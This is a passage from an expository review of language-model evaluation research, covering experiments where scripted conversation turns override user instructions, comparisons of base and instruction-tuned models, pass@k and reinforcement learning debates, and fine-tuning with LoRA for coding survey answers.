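Camassa and Shiller (2026) set up such a conflict in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. The user opens a conversation with an instruction, for example to answer every question with "USA", and a factual question. The researchers script the assistant's reply as "EU". They add more questions with the same scripted reply, and then the model has to answer a new question itself. Camassa and Shiller tried twelve conversation lengths between 1 and 50 scripted turns, with 35 sets of questions for each, and counted how often the model followed the instruction rather than the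 pattern.

They used 16 instructions. Five required a fixed output: "USA", a statement that the model loves or hates being helpful, or a statement that the Earth is round or flat. Eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian while the scripted turns translate into French, or answering in JavaScript while the scripted turns use Python. The other three were controls, which they ran on only three models. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction, averaged over all twelve lengths, and the first length at which the rate was 50% or less.

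| Model | Fixed outputs (%) | Turns to 50% | Tasks (%) | Turns to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | never | 70 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 50 | 57 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 16 | 67 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 8 | 62 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 2 | 54 | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10 | 1 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 |
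| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 2 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| Mean | 27 | | 43 | |

In this setting, models usually followed the demonstrations over the instructions. With fixed outputs, nine of the thirteen models followed the instructions at most 50% of the time after only three scripted turns. The means of 27% and 43% depend on the choice of conversation lengths, since half of the twelve lengths were eight turns or fewer, and a set with more long conversations would have produced lower means. Llama 3.3, however, still followed the fixed-output instructions 95% of the time after 50 contrary turns, and Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this.

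General ability was a poor predictor of whether models followed the instructions. Success with fixed outputs had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a benchmark of very hard science questions, or on IFBench, which tests instruction-following. Success with tasks had a correlation of 0.55 with IFBench scores, just short of significance with thirteen models. Training after the base-model stage did affect results for OLMo 3.1, whose developer has released the intermediate versions. The version with only supervised fine-tuning followed 4% of instructions in both groups. Further training on people's or models' preferences between answers raised this to 11% for fixed outputs and 22% for tasks, and a final stage of reinforcement learning did not change either figure.

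The paper reports two different pairs of figures for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The main results list 10% on fixed outputs and one turn to reach 50%, while the comparison with the reasoning version lists 17% and two turns. Camassa and Shiller don't explain the difference. The second pair is identical to GPT-5.2's result on one of the control instructions, so a row may have been copied into the wrong table, but the match could be a coincidence. Both results are low, and the paper's conclusions hold with either one.

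### Why tasks lasted longer than fixed phrases

Eleven of the thirteen models kept following their instructions better when given a task than when told to repeat a phrase. With a task, the model has to use the question, and its answers vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller designed the controls to separate the effects of these two differences.

In one control, the model has to label each question "science" or "humanities", while the answer in the scripted turns is always "economics". This task requires reading the question, but the answer is only one word. In the other two controls, the model has to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal while the scripted turns are about geography, or the reverse. These answers vary a great deal.

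| Instruction followed (%) | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| Label the question | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Write about an animal | 40 | 94 | 73 |
| Write about geography | 42 | 79 | 51 |
| Average of the eight tasks | 38 | 57 | 70 |

Gemma and GPT-5.2 followed the instruction little better when labelling the question than when repeating a phrase, but at least as well when writing freely as on the ordinary tasks. Camassa and Shiller infer that varied output protects an instruction and that engaging with the question doesn't. They set Llama 3.3 aside because it was near its ceiling on the controls. That is true of labelling, at 93%, but its free-writing scores of 73% and 51% are far below its 99% for a fixed phrase. So varied output went with *less* instruction-following in one of the three models, and the older Llama 3.1 also did worse on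 tasks than on fixed phrases. The explanation fits two models well but may not be general. The free-writing answers were also longer, and the controls don't separate the effects of length and variety.

The labelling control is the most relevant for anyone who runs benchmarks, because benchmark questions often require a single letter or word as the answer. If a few demonstrations show the wrong form of answer, many models will probably copy it regardless of the instruction.

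### Reasoning, trained values and self-prediction

Letting a model reason before it answered helped a lot. Hermes-4 went from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2 rose to about 65% on fixed outputs and from 57% to 92% on tasks. (Another table gives 53% for what seems to be the same fixed-output test of the reasoning version, so this figure is also uncertain, but the improvement is large on any reading.)

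Camassa and Shiller print three of Hermes-4's chains of thought from cases where it still followed the pattern, and each shows a different failure. In one, after eight turns of "EU", the model correctly inferred that the earlier replies were mistakes and that every answer from then on should be "USA", but it still answered "EU". In another, it inferred from the earlier replies that the assistant could not say anything negative about being helpful. In the third, after 43 French translations, it concluded that the user had probably meant French and written Russian by mistake.

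The third of these is not obviously a failure. The user had received 43 French translations without complaint, and a human assistant might well have concluded the same. Camassa and Shiller reasonably define it as a broken instruction, but their scores mix cases where the model lost track of the instruction with cases where the conversation gave reason to doubt it.

Instructions that fitted a model's training tended to last longer. On average, models followed the instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. For the instructions about a round and a flat Earth, the figures were 33% and 23%. Much of the difference comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the agreeable or true instructions 87% of the time and the disagreeable or false ones 6% of the time. Without it, the average gap over both pairs would fall from 12 points to about 6.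 When the models had to work a liking or dislike of helpfulness into longer answers, the gap averaged only 4 points and varied widely between models, from 48 points in the expected direction for GPT-5.2 to 51 in the opposite direction for Kimi K2.

In the trials with fixed outputs only, Camassa and Shiller also asked the models, just before the final question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average. Always predicting the pattern would have been right about 73% of the time, because that is how often the models followed it in these trials. The models tended to underestimate how often they would follow the instruction, predicting it in 14% of trials and doing it in 27%. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but followed it 93% of the time.

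Asking models to predict their own behaviour changed what some of them did. After making a prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 41% to 14% and GPT-5.2 rose from 10% to 33%. A tester who asks a model how it will behave therefore can't assume that it would have behaved the same way without the question.

### One sentence that reverses an instruction

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) used a single sentence as contrary evidence instead of fifty scripted turns. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. They did this for 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words and measured the probability of each word in the pair as the next token.

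The instruction alone worked. On average, the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59%, and the probability of the ordinary one fell from 18% to 2%. Next, they put one more sentence between the instruction and the sentence to complete, without saying how it related to either. There were four combinations, which the mouse and the letter can illustrate:

| Instruction | Sentence in between | Effect on the completion |
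|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Reverses to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Reverses to "letter" |
| "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakens "mouse" but does not reverse it |

In the first two rows the model completes the sentence about the cat, and in the last two it completes a sentence about mailing something in an envelope. Without a redefinition, the sentence in between had very little effect. Goworek and Dubossarsky conclude that the model interprets an instruction in light of the usage that follows it.

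The relation between the instruction and the sentence seems to matter. A simple preference for whichever of the two words the model has just seen, once the instruction has introduced both, would explain the first three rows but not the fourth, where the sentence contains "mouse" and the probability of "mouse" goes down. But the evidence comes from one model of 14 billion parameters, and the 870 pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 30 words. Larger models might keep to the definition, or might reverse even more readily if they are better at picking up implied meanings.

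### What explains the override

One possible explanation is distance, since the instruction comes at the start of the conversation and every scripted turn pushes it further from the answer. Models are sensitive to position. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When both were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the range was 23% to 63%. The Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed each about equally often.

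But distance can't be the main reason in the scripted conversations. Four models were at or below 50% on fixed outputs after a single contrary turn, when the instruction was only a few lines back. Most models also followed the instruction more often in the task-based turns, where longer replies put it further away for the same number of turns. Distance may still contribute in long conversations. Measuring its effect would require filling the same number of turns with ordinary answers that show no rival pattern, or repeating the instruction just before the last question. Laddha and colleagues don't settle this either, because they set one instruction against another and used no demonstrations.

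A second explanation is that the model imitates the assistant's earlier turns more or less automatically. There is evidence of this when the model wrote those turns itself. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied models that act step by step in games, mazes and online shops. As the history grew, the models paid more attention to their own past replies, especially to the words at the same position in those replies. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 over eight environments when it kept its whole history and 68.9 when the program cleared most of it at intervals. Clearing the history also removes old mistakes and clutter, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that imitation lowered the score. But Wan and colleagues also trained the model to prefer the actions it chose with a short history. This training reduced the attention to matching positions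 and raised the average from 64.9 to 67.4 with the same amount of history in view.

The model may instead reason, well or badly, about what the earlier turns imply. Both seem to happen. Hermes-4 seemed to copy when it answered "EU" right after deciding to say "USA", but to infer when it decided that the user wanted French. Simple copying also can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 followed agreeable or true instructions so much more often than opposing ones, because the phrases differ by only a word. It also doesn't explain how one sentence could reverse a redefinition, since that prompt has no repeated pattern to copy.

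The experiments provide the least evidence on whether it matters that the demonstrations are the assistant's own turns. In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, the demonstrations look like the model's own past behaviour, which a model may have a stronger tendency to continue than the plain examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. They came closest to testing this with a variant in which the instruction warned the model that the researchers had fixed the earlier answers. They ran it on six models with the "USA" instruction and fewer trials. Five improved, with Gemma-3 12B going from 14% to 54% and Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, which they attribute to noise, but the fall is very large for noise with 15 trials at each of several lengths. The average gain over the six models was 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

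A direct test would present the same contrary answers twice, once as the assistant's turns and once as labelled examples inside the user's message. Until then, the 27% and 43% apply only to conversations, and may be too low or too high for a prompt like the firm's, which has the manual's rule at the top and five old messages underneath. The firm could run this test with a few dozen late refunds. It would need to check the codes, because the model may not point out the contradiction. In the tests by Laddha and colleagues, a keyword search found that at most 3% of the replies that chose one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged about it.

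## Base models and instruction-tuned models under the same test

Nearly all the models in the conflict experiments were instruction-tuned, so even those that broke an instruction produced an answer of some kind. A base model may not, which makes its zero-shot score hard to interpret. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to repeat a question, add further questions, supply some background, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer. A base model that scores 20% on a benchmark may have attempted every question and got a fifth of them right, or attempted only a quarter of the questions and got four fifths of those right.

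### Tuning on other tasks

FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues trained on datasets rewritten as instructions, was the first large demonstration that instruction tuning raises zero-shot scores. They sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. To test each cluster, they trained a separate copy of the model on only the other clusters, so a good translation score could not come from translation examples in the tuning data.

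Zero-shot FLAN did better than its own base model on most datasets and beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25. In the GPT-3 comparison, Wei and colleagues chose the wording of each instruction by its score on labelled development data. Perez and colleagues count examples used this way, and by that rule these zero-shot scores used many labelled examples.

Copies of the model that saw only inputs and outputs in training, without instructions, did much worse on new tasks, which suggests that practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or passage. Instructions seem to add little to these tasks because a base model already finishes sentences without them.

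Even after instruction tuning, adding up to 16 demonstrations improved FLAN's scores in every task cluster. They helped most on tasks where many outputs are possible, such as translation or turning structured data into sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations made the output format clearer.

### The argument that tuning mostly gives access

Many researchers concluded from results like these that instruction tuning mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach. Zhou and colleagues gave this idea its usual name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, in 2023, after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and finding that it compared well with ChatGPT. The argument runs roughly as follows:

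- Training on text has already given the base model the knowledge and skills that the tuned model shows.
- The base model scores badly zero-shot mainly because it doesn't identify the task or doesn't answer in a usable form.
- Instruction tuning changes too little in the model to teach it much that is new.
- A prompt that makes the task and the form of the answer clear should therefore bring the base model close to the tuned one.

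Lin and colleagues compared a base model with its tuned version token by token to test how much tuning changes the output. They had the tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 questions. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point. The base model's top-ranked token matched the tuned model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three included that token 92.2% of the time. The models differed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as "However", "Thank" or the start of a safety warning. They mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts.

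This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the base model predicted each token from the tuned model's answer up to that point. Once an answer has begun with a sensible plan, the next word is often easy to predict. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens that the base model would have been unlikely to choose, and a different choice at any of them could have changed the rest of its own answer.

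They also tested the prediction directly. They wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains a general description of a helpful assistant and three fixed questions with polite, well-organised answers, and gave it to base models. OpenAI models then scored the answers to 1,000 requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety, each from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

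| Model | Base, zero-shot | Base with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Three examples closed most of the gap for one model and more than closed it for the other two. But several of the six qualities are largely matters of style, which three examples can show. Lin and colleagues also warn that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, coding and agents.

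### Where demonstrations fell short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, each with a follow-up question, which GPT-4 marks out of 10. In all nine pairs they tested, the tuned model had the higher average. Four of the pairs show the pattern:

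| Model | Base with URIAL, first question | Tuned, first question | Base with URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Only Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own study, did better on the first question as base models than as tuned models. Llama-3 70B and GPT-4 did much better with tuning than with the prompt, perhaps because their developers had tuned them more thoroughly.

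The large gaps on the follow-up question arise partly because the prompt's examples stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two questions each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and three more such examples raised it to 6.71. The instruction-tuned version scored 7.73. Adding single-question examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

They also found that much of URIAL's performance came from the decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had used settings that always pick the most likely token and penalise repetition. With these, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. With other settings the base model often did much worse, while the tuned model hardly changed. A base model may therefore score low just because the tester chose poor decoding settings.

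These results count against the prediction that a clear prompt is enough. They don't show that tuning taught the models anything new, since a better prompt might have improved the base models' results. Zhao and colleagues used the same sets of examples, ranging in size from 3 to 4,000, either as demonstrations or for fine-tuning. With high-quality examples, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

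### Correlated scores

*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, 2025) supports the access view with a correlation. The three researchers instruction-tuned Llama-2, in two sizes, and Mistral 7B on FLAN-style data, 90 times in all under different conditions. They then compared the tuned models, zero-shot, with their base models, few-shot, over a range of tasks. The tuned models generally did well on the same tasks as the few-shot base models, and the correlation between the rankings was statistically significant.

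Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the original training text limits what a tuned model can do, much as it limits the base model. A rank correlation between the two models' task scores can't establish this. Some tasks are harder than others, so the scores of almost any two competent models will put them in a similar order. If one model scores 10, 20 and 30 on three tasks and another scores 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is perfect, although the second model is far better. For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't follow from the researchers' finding that harder prompts, including some translated into Scottish Gaelic, lowered the scores of both kinds of model.

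Six tasks unlike anything in the tuning data provide a more useful comparison. The tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not solve with demonstrations. The access view predicts this, but the evidence is limited to those six tasks and to models of at most 13 billion parameters that had no reinforcement learning.

Even a tuned model can score zero because of the form the answer must take, so a rise from zero after tuning is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 tuned models the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, and accepted only the bare label of the right option. Two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models scored about 0% when the options were labelled A to D and about 64% when they were labelled 1 to 4, though their knowledge of the subjects was the same in both cases.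 A rise from zero is evidence of something new only if the weaker model attempted the task many times, in a form the scoring program could read, and still failed.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the usual measure for many attempts. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Testers usually draw a larger number $n$ of answers to each problem, count the correct ones, $c$, and estimate

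$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ include no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, the fraction is 56/252, so pass@5 is 78%, while pass@1 is 20%.

Pass@k favours models that spread their guesses widely. Suppose one model always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 40, while a second has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. At pass@1 the first scores 60% and the second 10%. At pass@20 the first still scores 60%, but the second scores $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing reaches 99.7% at pass@20. A high pass@k therefore shows that at least one of the k attempts was right, but not that the model can reliably produce a right answer or recognise one among its attempts.

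### A comparison on GSM8K and MedCalc

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@20 to compare eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The benchmarks include GSM8K and MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. In the zero-shot setting, the base model did better on GSM8K in seven of the eight pairs, often by a wide margin. The table shows four of the pairs.

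| GSM8K, pass@20 (%) | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 demonstrations | Tuned, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The tuned models' zero-shot scores can't be an accurate measure of their mathematical ability. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below a tuned model with 0.6 billion. Cheng and colleagues got about 96% on the same benchmark with a tuned model much smaller than Kimi K2, in a single zero-shot attempt.

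The more likely cause is that the two kinds of model were tested differently. For the base models, Munjal and colleagues used a method that starts each of the 20 answers with a different first token, and a small language model then extracted the final answer from the text. The tuned models had to write their answers in JSON, a strict data format, at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0.05 the 20 answers would have been nearly identical, so the tuned models had little more than one attempt compared with the base models' 20. Munjal and colleagues leave testing both with the same sampling method to future work.

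With eight demonstrations, all eight instruction-tuned models improved, by up to 33 points, and they then outscored their base models in four of the eight pairs and trailed in the other four. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend more on examples than base models do, but the examples may just have helped the tuned models produce answers in the required format.

They also write that demonstrations improve the base models on both benchmarks, but their figures are mixed. Across eight models and two benchmarks, demonstrations raised the score in ten of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in six. On GSM8K, four models improved and four got worse, and the average gain of 2.3 points came almost entirely from one model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3. Several base models already scored above 95% zero-shot, which left them little room to improve.

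On MedCalc, where the few-shot prompt held one demonstration, six base models scored higher than they did zero-shot and two scored lower. But some of these figures look like copying errors. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and the small Llama-3 come from different developers, yet their zero-shot scores are identical in six of the seven categories of calculation. Qwen3-8B's zero-shot scores match Qwen3-0.6B's scores with a demonstration in all seven. Both falls and two of the rises depend on these scores. The other four models all improved, by 9 to 16 points. A demonstration seems to have helped the larger base models with clinical calculations, which often follow a fixed formula or scoring rule, while demonstrations seem to have done little for most base models in school arithmetic.

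In the same study, instruction tuning raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's score on Math-500, a selection of competition problems, from 29.0% to 67.2%. Wei and colleagues found in 2021 that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, so newer tuning methods evidently suit small models better, at least in mathematics. The choice of scoring program could also decide the comparison between base and tuned models. The base version of Qwen3-14B led its tuned version by 10.8 points on Math-500 with one program and by 0.8 with another.

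### Reinforcement learning and the limits of the base model

The debate over whether tuning adds abilities is now about reinforcement learning with checked answers. In this method, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning at many values of $k$. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at pass@128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find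 solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some others.

Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They also found that the curves crossed in the same way in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

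Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that the checks should cover every solution. They counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and training did not improve results on Minerva. The judge is itself a trained reasoning model, so it may favor solutions written in that style, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its judgments by hand.

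They add a short proof that rewarding answers also rewards reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of sampled solutions with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for faulty reasoning. The training method scores each solution by how far its reward lies above the group's average, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$. For a correctly reasoned solution, this comes on average to

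$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

which is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common, even though the program looks only at the answer. But the proof assumes that the model already produces some sound solutions. It explains how they become more frequent, and Yue and colleagues would not disagree with that.

If every solution in the group is wrong, all of them receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this limit in ordinary training of this kind and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a stronger view, that such training can only select among what the base model already produces. Taken literally, this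 excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. In practice, the limit depends on how many samples the base model would need to find a solution. Training on easier problems can also change how a model approaches harder ones, so that it finds solutions it almost never found before often enough to learn from them.

Wen and colleagues have some evidence of this. They marked as hard the training problems that Qwen2.5-32B got wrong in all 64 attempts, and the share of correct answers on these rose from zero during training. However, a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still fail all 64 about half the time. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model first failed and then solved after training. The base model solved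 all 29 when given up to 64 attempts at each, and about a quarter of its single attempts were right. Yet a longer training run in the same study raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even under a lenient parser, so the gain did not come only from better formatting.

So far, short training runs seem mostly to make models more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find, while longer runs may add new ones. Wen and colleagues also cite Liu and colleagues, who saw new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, and Chen and colleagues, who found gains up to pass@1,024. Most of these experiments used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and results could differ for larger ones.

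There is less doubt that training on another model's solutions can add new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model over the whole range of $k$. When instruction tuning includes such solutions, it is hard to argue that the tuning only gives access to abilities the base model already had.

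### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives each model a prompt in its own format. A base model needs a text whose natural continuation is the answer, and a tuned model needs an instruction in the conversation layout its developer used in training. Wei and colleagues followed this approach when they tested FLAN's base model with GPT-3's prompts. To keep conditions equal, Yue and colleagues gave their mathematics base models the same zero-shot prompts used in reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. This often led the base models to produce badly formatted or nonsensical text, so part of the trained models' lead at pass@1 may be a difference in format.

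Both models should also have the same demonstrations. Comparing a few-shot base model with a zero-shot tuned one, as Bigoulaeva and colleagues did, changes two things at once. Testing each model both with and without the same examples separates the effect of tuning from that of the examples. (If one model has met similar tasks in earlier training, equal prompts don't make up for it.)

Finally, the same program should score all the answers, and for pass@k both models need the same number of attempts and an equal chance to vary them. Since base models are more sensitive to decoding settings, the tester should search the same range of settings for each model on separate development questions. The choice of $k$ depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether a base model can ever sort a late refund correctly may look at pass@100. The invented firm needs pass@1, because its software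 cannot identify which of a hundred codes is correct.

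## What fine-tuning on the task adds, and what it misses

If no prompt sorts the late refunds correctly, the hypothetical firm can fine-tune a model on its old messages. Fine-tuning often gives the highest of the three scores because it supplies information that the clerks had and the model lacked. Safety evaluators also fine-tune a model briefly when they suspect it already has an ability that prompts fail to bring out.

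### How fine-tuning changes a model

Each training example pairs a prompt with the desired output. For the firm, the prompt is an instruction plus an old message, and the output is the clerk's code. The training program reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the correct output, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM*, a study of patients' messages, write the quantity that training reduces, for one example, as

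$$-\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t \ln P(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for output tokens and 0 for prompt tokens, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the instructions. If the correct output is the single token B2 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the example contributes 1.61 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it contributes 0.11. The program usually goes through the whole training set several times, and each pass is called an epoch.

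Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. This takes a lot of memory, since the program also stores two running averages for each weight it adjusts. Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large rectangular grids, or matrices. If the matrix $W_0$ turns an input $a$ into an output $h$, the model with LoRA computes

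$$h = W_0 a + BAa.$$

$W_0$ is an $n_{\text{out}} \times n_{\text{in}}$ matrix, $B$ is $n_{\text{out}} \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times n_{\text{in}}$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together hold $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses $r = 8$. A square matrix of that width has 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536, about 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory by a factor of three. Their results matched or beat full fine-tuning on all four models or model families they tried.

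LoRA's small addition can change a layer's output in only $r$ independent directions. This seems to matter little when the training set is small. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* notes that fine-tuning data contain megabits or gigabits, while a large model's weights contain a terabit. According to a Hugging Face guide, the lab found that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computing. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so two models with the same score on the task may still differ on other tasks.

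Either method can teach the model conventions that a short prompt can't, because several thousand old messages include many late refunds. A very long prompt could include many of these messages, but general-purpose models don't always make good use of so many examples, as the tests on tabular data showed. Fine-tuning also requires the firm to retrain the model whenever it changes its codes, which prompting avoids.

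### Coding survey answers

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, measured all three conditions on a task much like the firm's. A German panel survey asks its members why they take part. Two researchers had sorted 5,072 of the short answers into 22 categories, such as curiosity, fun, or the money that members receive. von der Heyde and colleagues then gave the job to GPT-4o, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and Mistral NeMo. They tried a plain list of the categories, a list with written definitions, and a prompt with one demonstration per category. They fine-tuned only GPT-4o, on 4,048 answers, and tested it on the other 1,024 with the zero-shot prompt.

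The main measure was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored about 0.7 with all three prompts, 0.71 with demonstrations, and 0.87 after fine-tuning. Demonstrations raised the zero-shot scores of the two open models by 0.18 each, but both still scored well below GPT-4o.

Much of GPT-4o's gain from fine-tuning came from two catch-all categories. The human coders had filed answers such as "don't know" or "xxx" under "no reason". With prompting alone, GPT-4o failed to give a category to more than 60% of these answers, apparently because it treated them as containing no response. That is a reasonable reading of "xxx", but it differs from the coders' convention. After fine-tuning, only four answers in the test set lacked a category.

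von der Heyde and colleagues attribute the jump largely to these catch-all categories. They can't account for all of it, however. Two categories out of 22 can raise a plain average by at most 0.09, and the score rose by 0.16. The rest must come from other categories, six of which also improved a lot.

In 2022, Haensch and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simple kind of classifier, on 5,000 coded answers from the same survey. Its median F1 across categories was 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the best few-shot model and 0.88 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. The support vector machine contains far less information about language than GPT-4o, so its advantage over the prompted models probably came from the coders' decisions in its training data. Von der Heyde and colleagues contrast this result with British work on what people consider the most important political issue, where prompted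 models beat such classifiers. The categories there may be closer to how people ordinarily talk about the subject.

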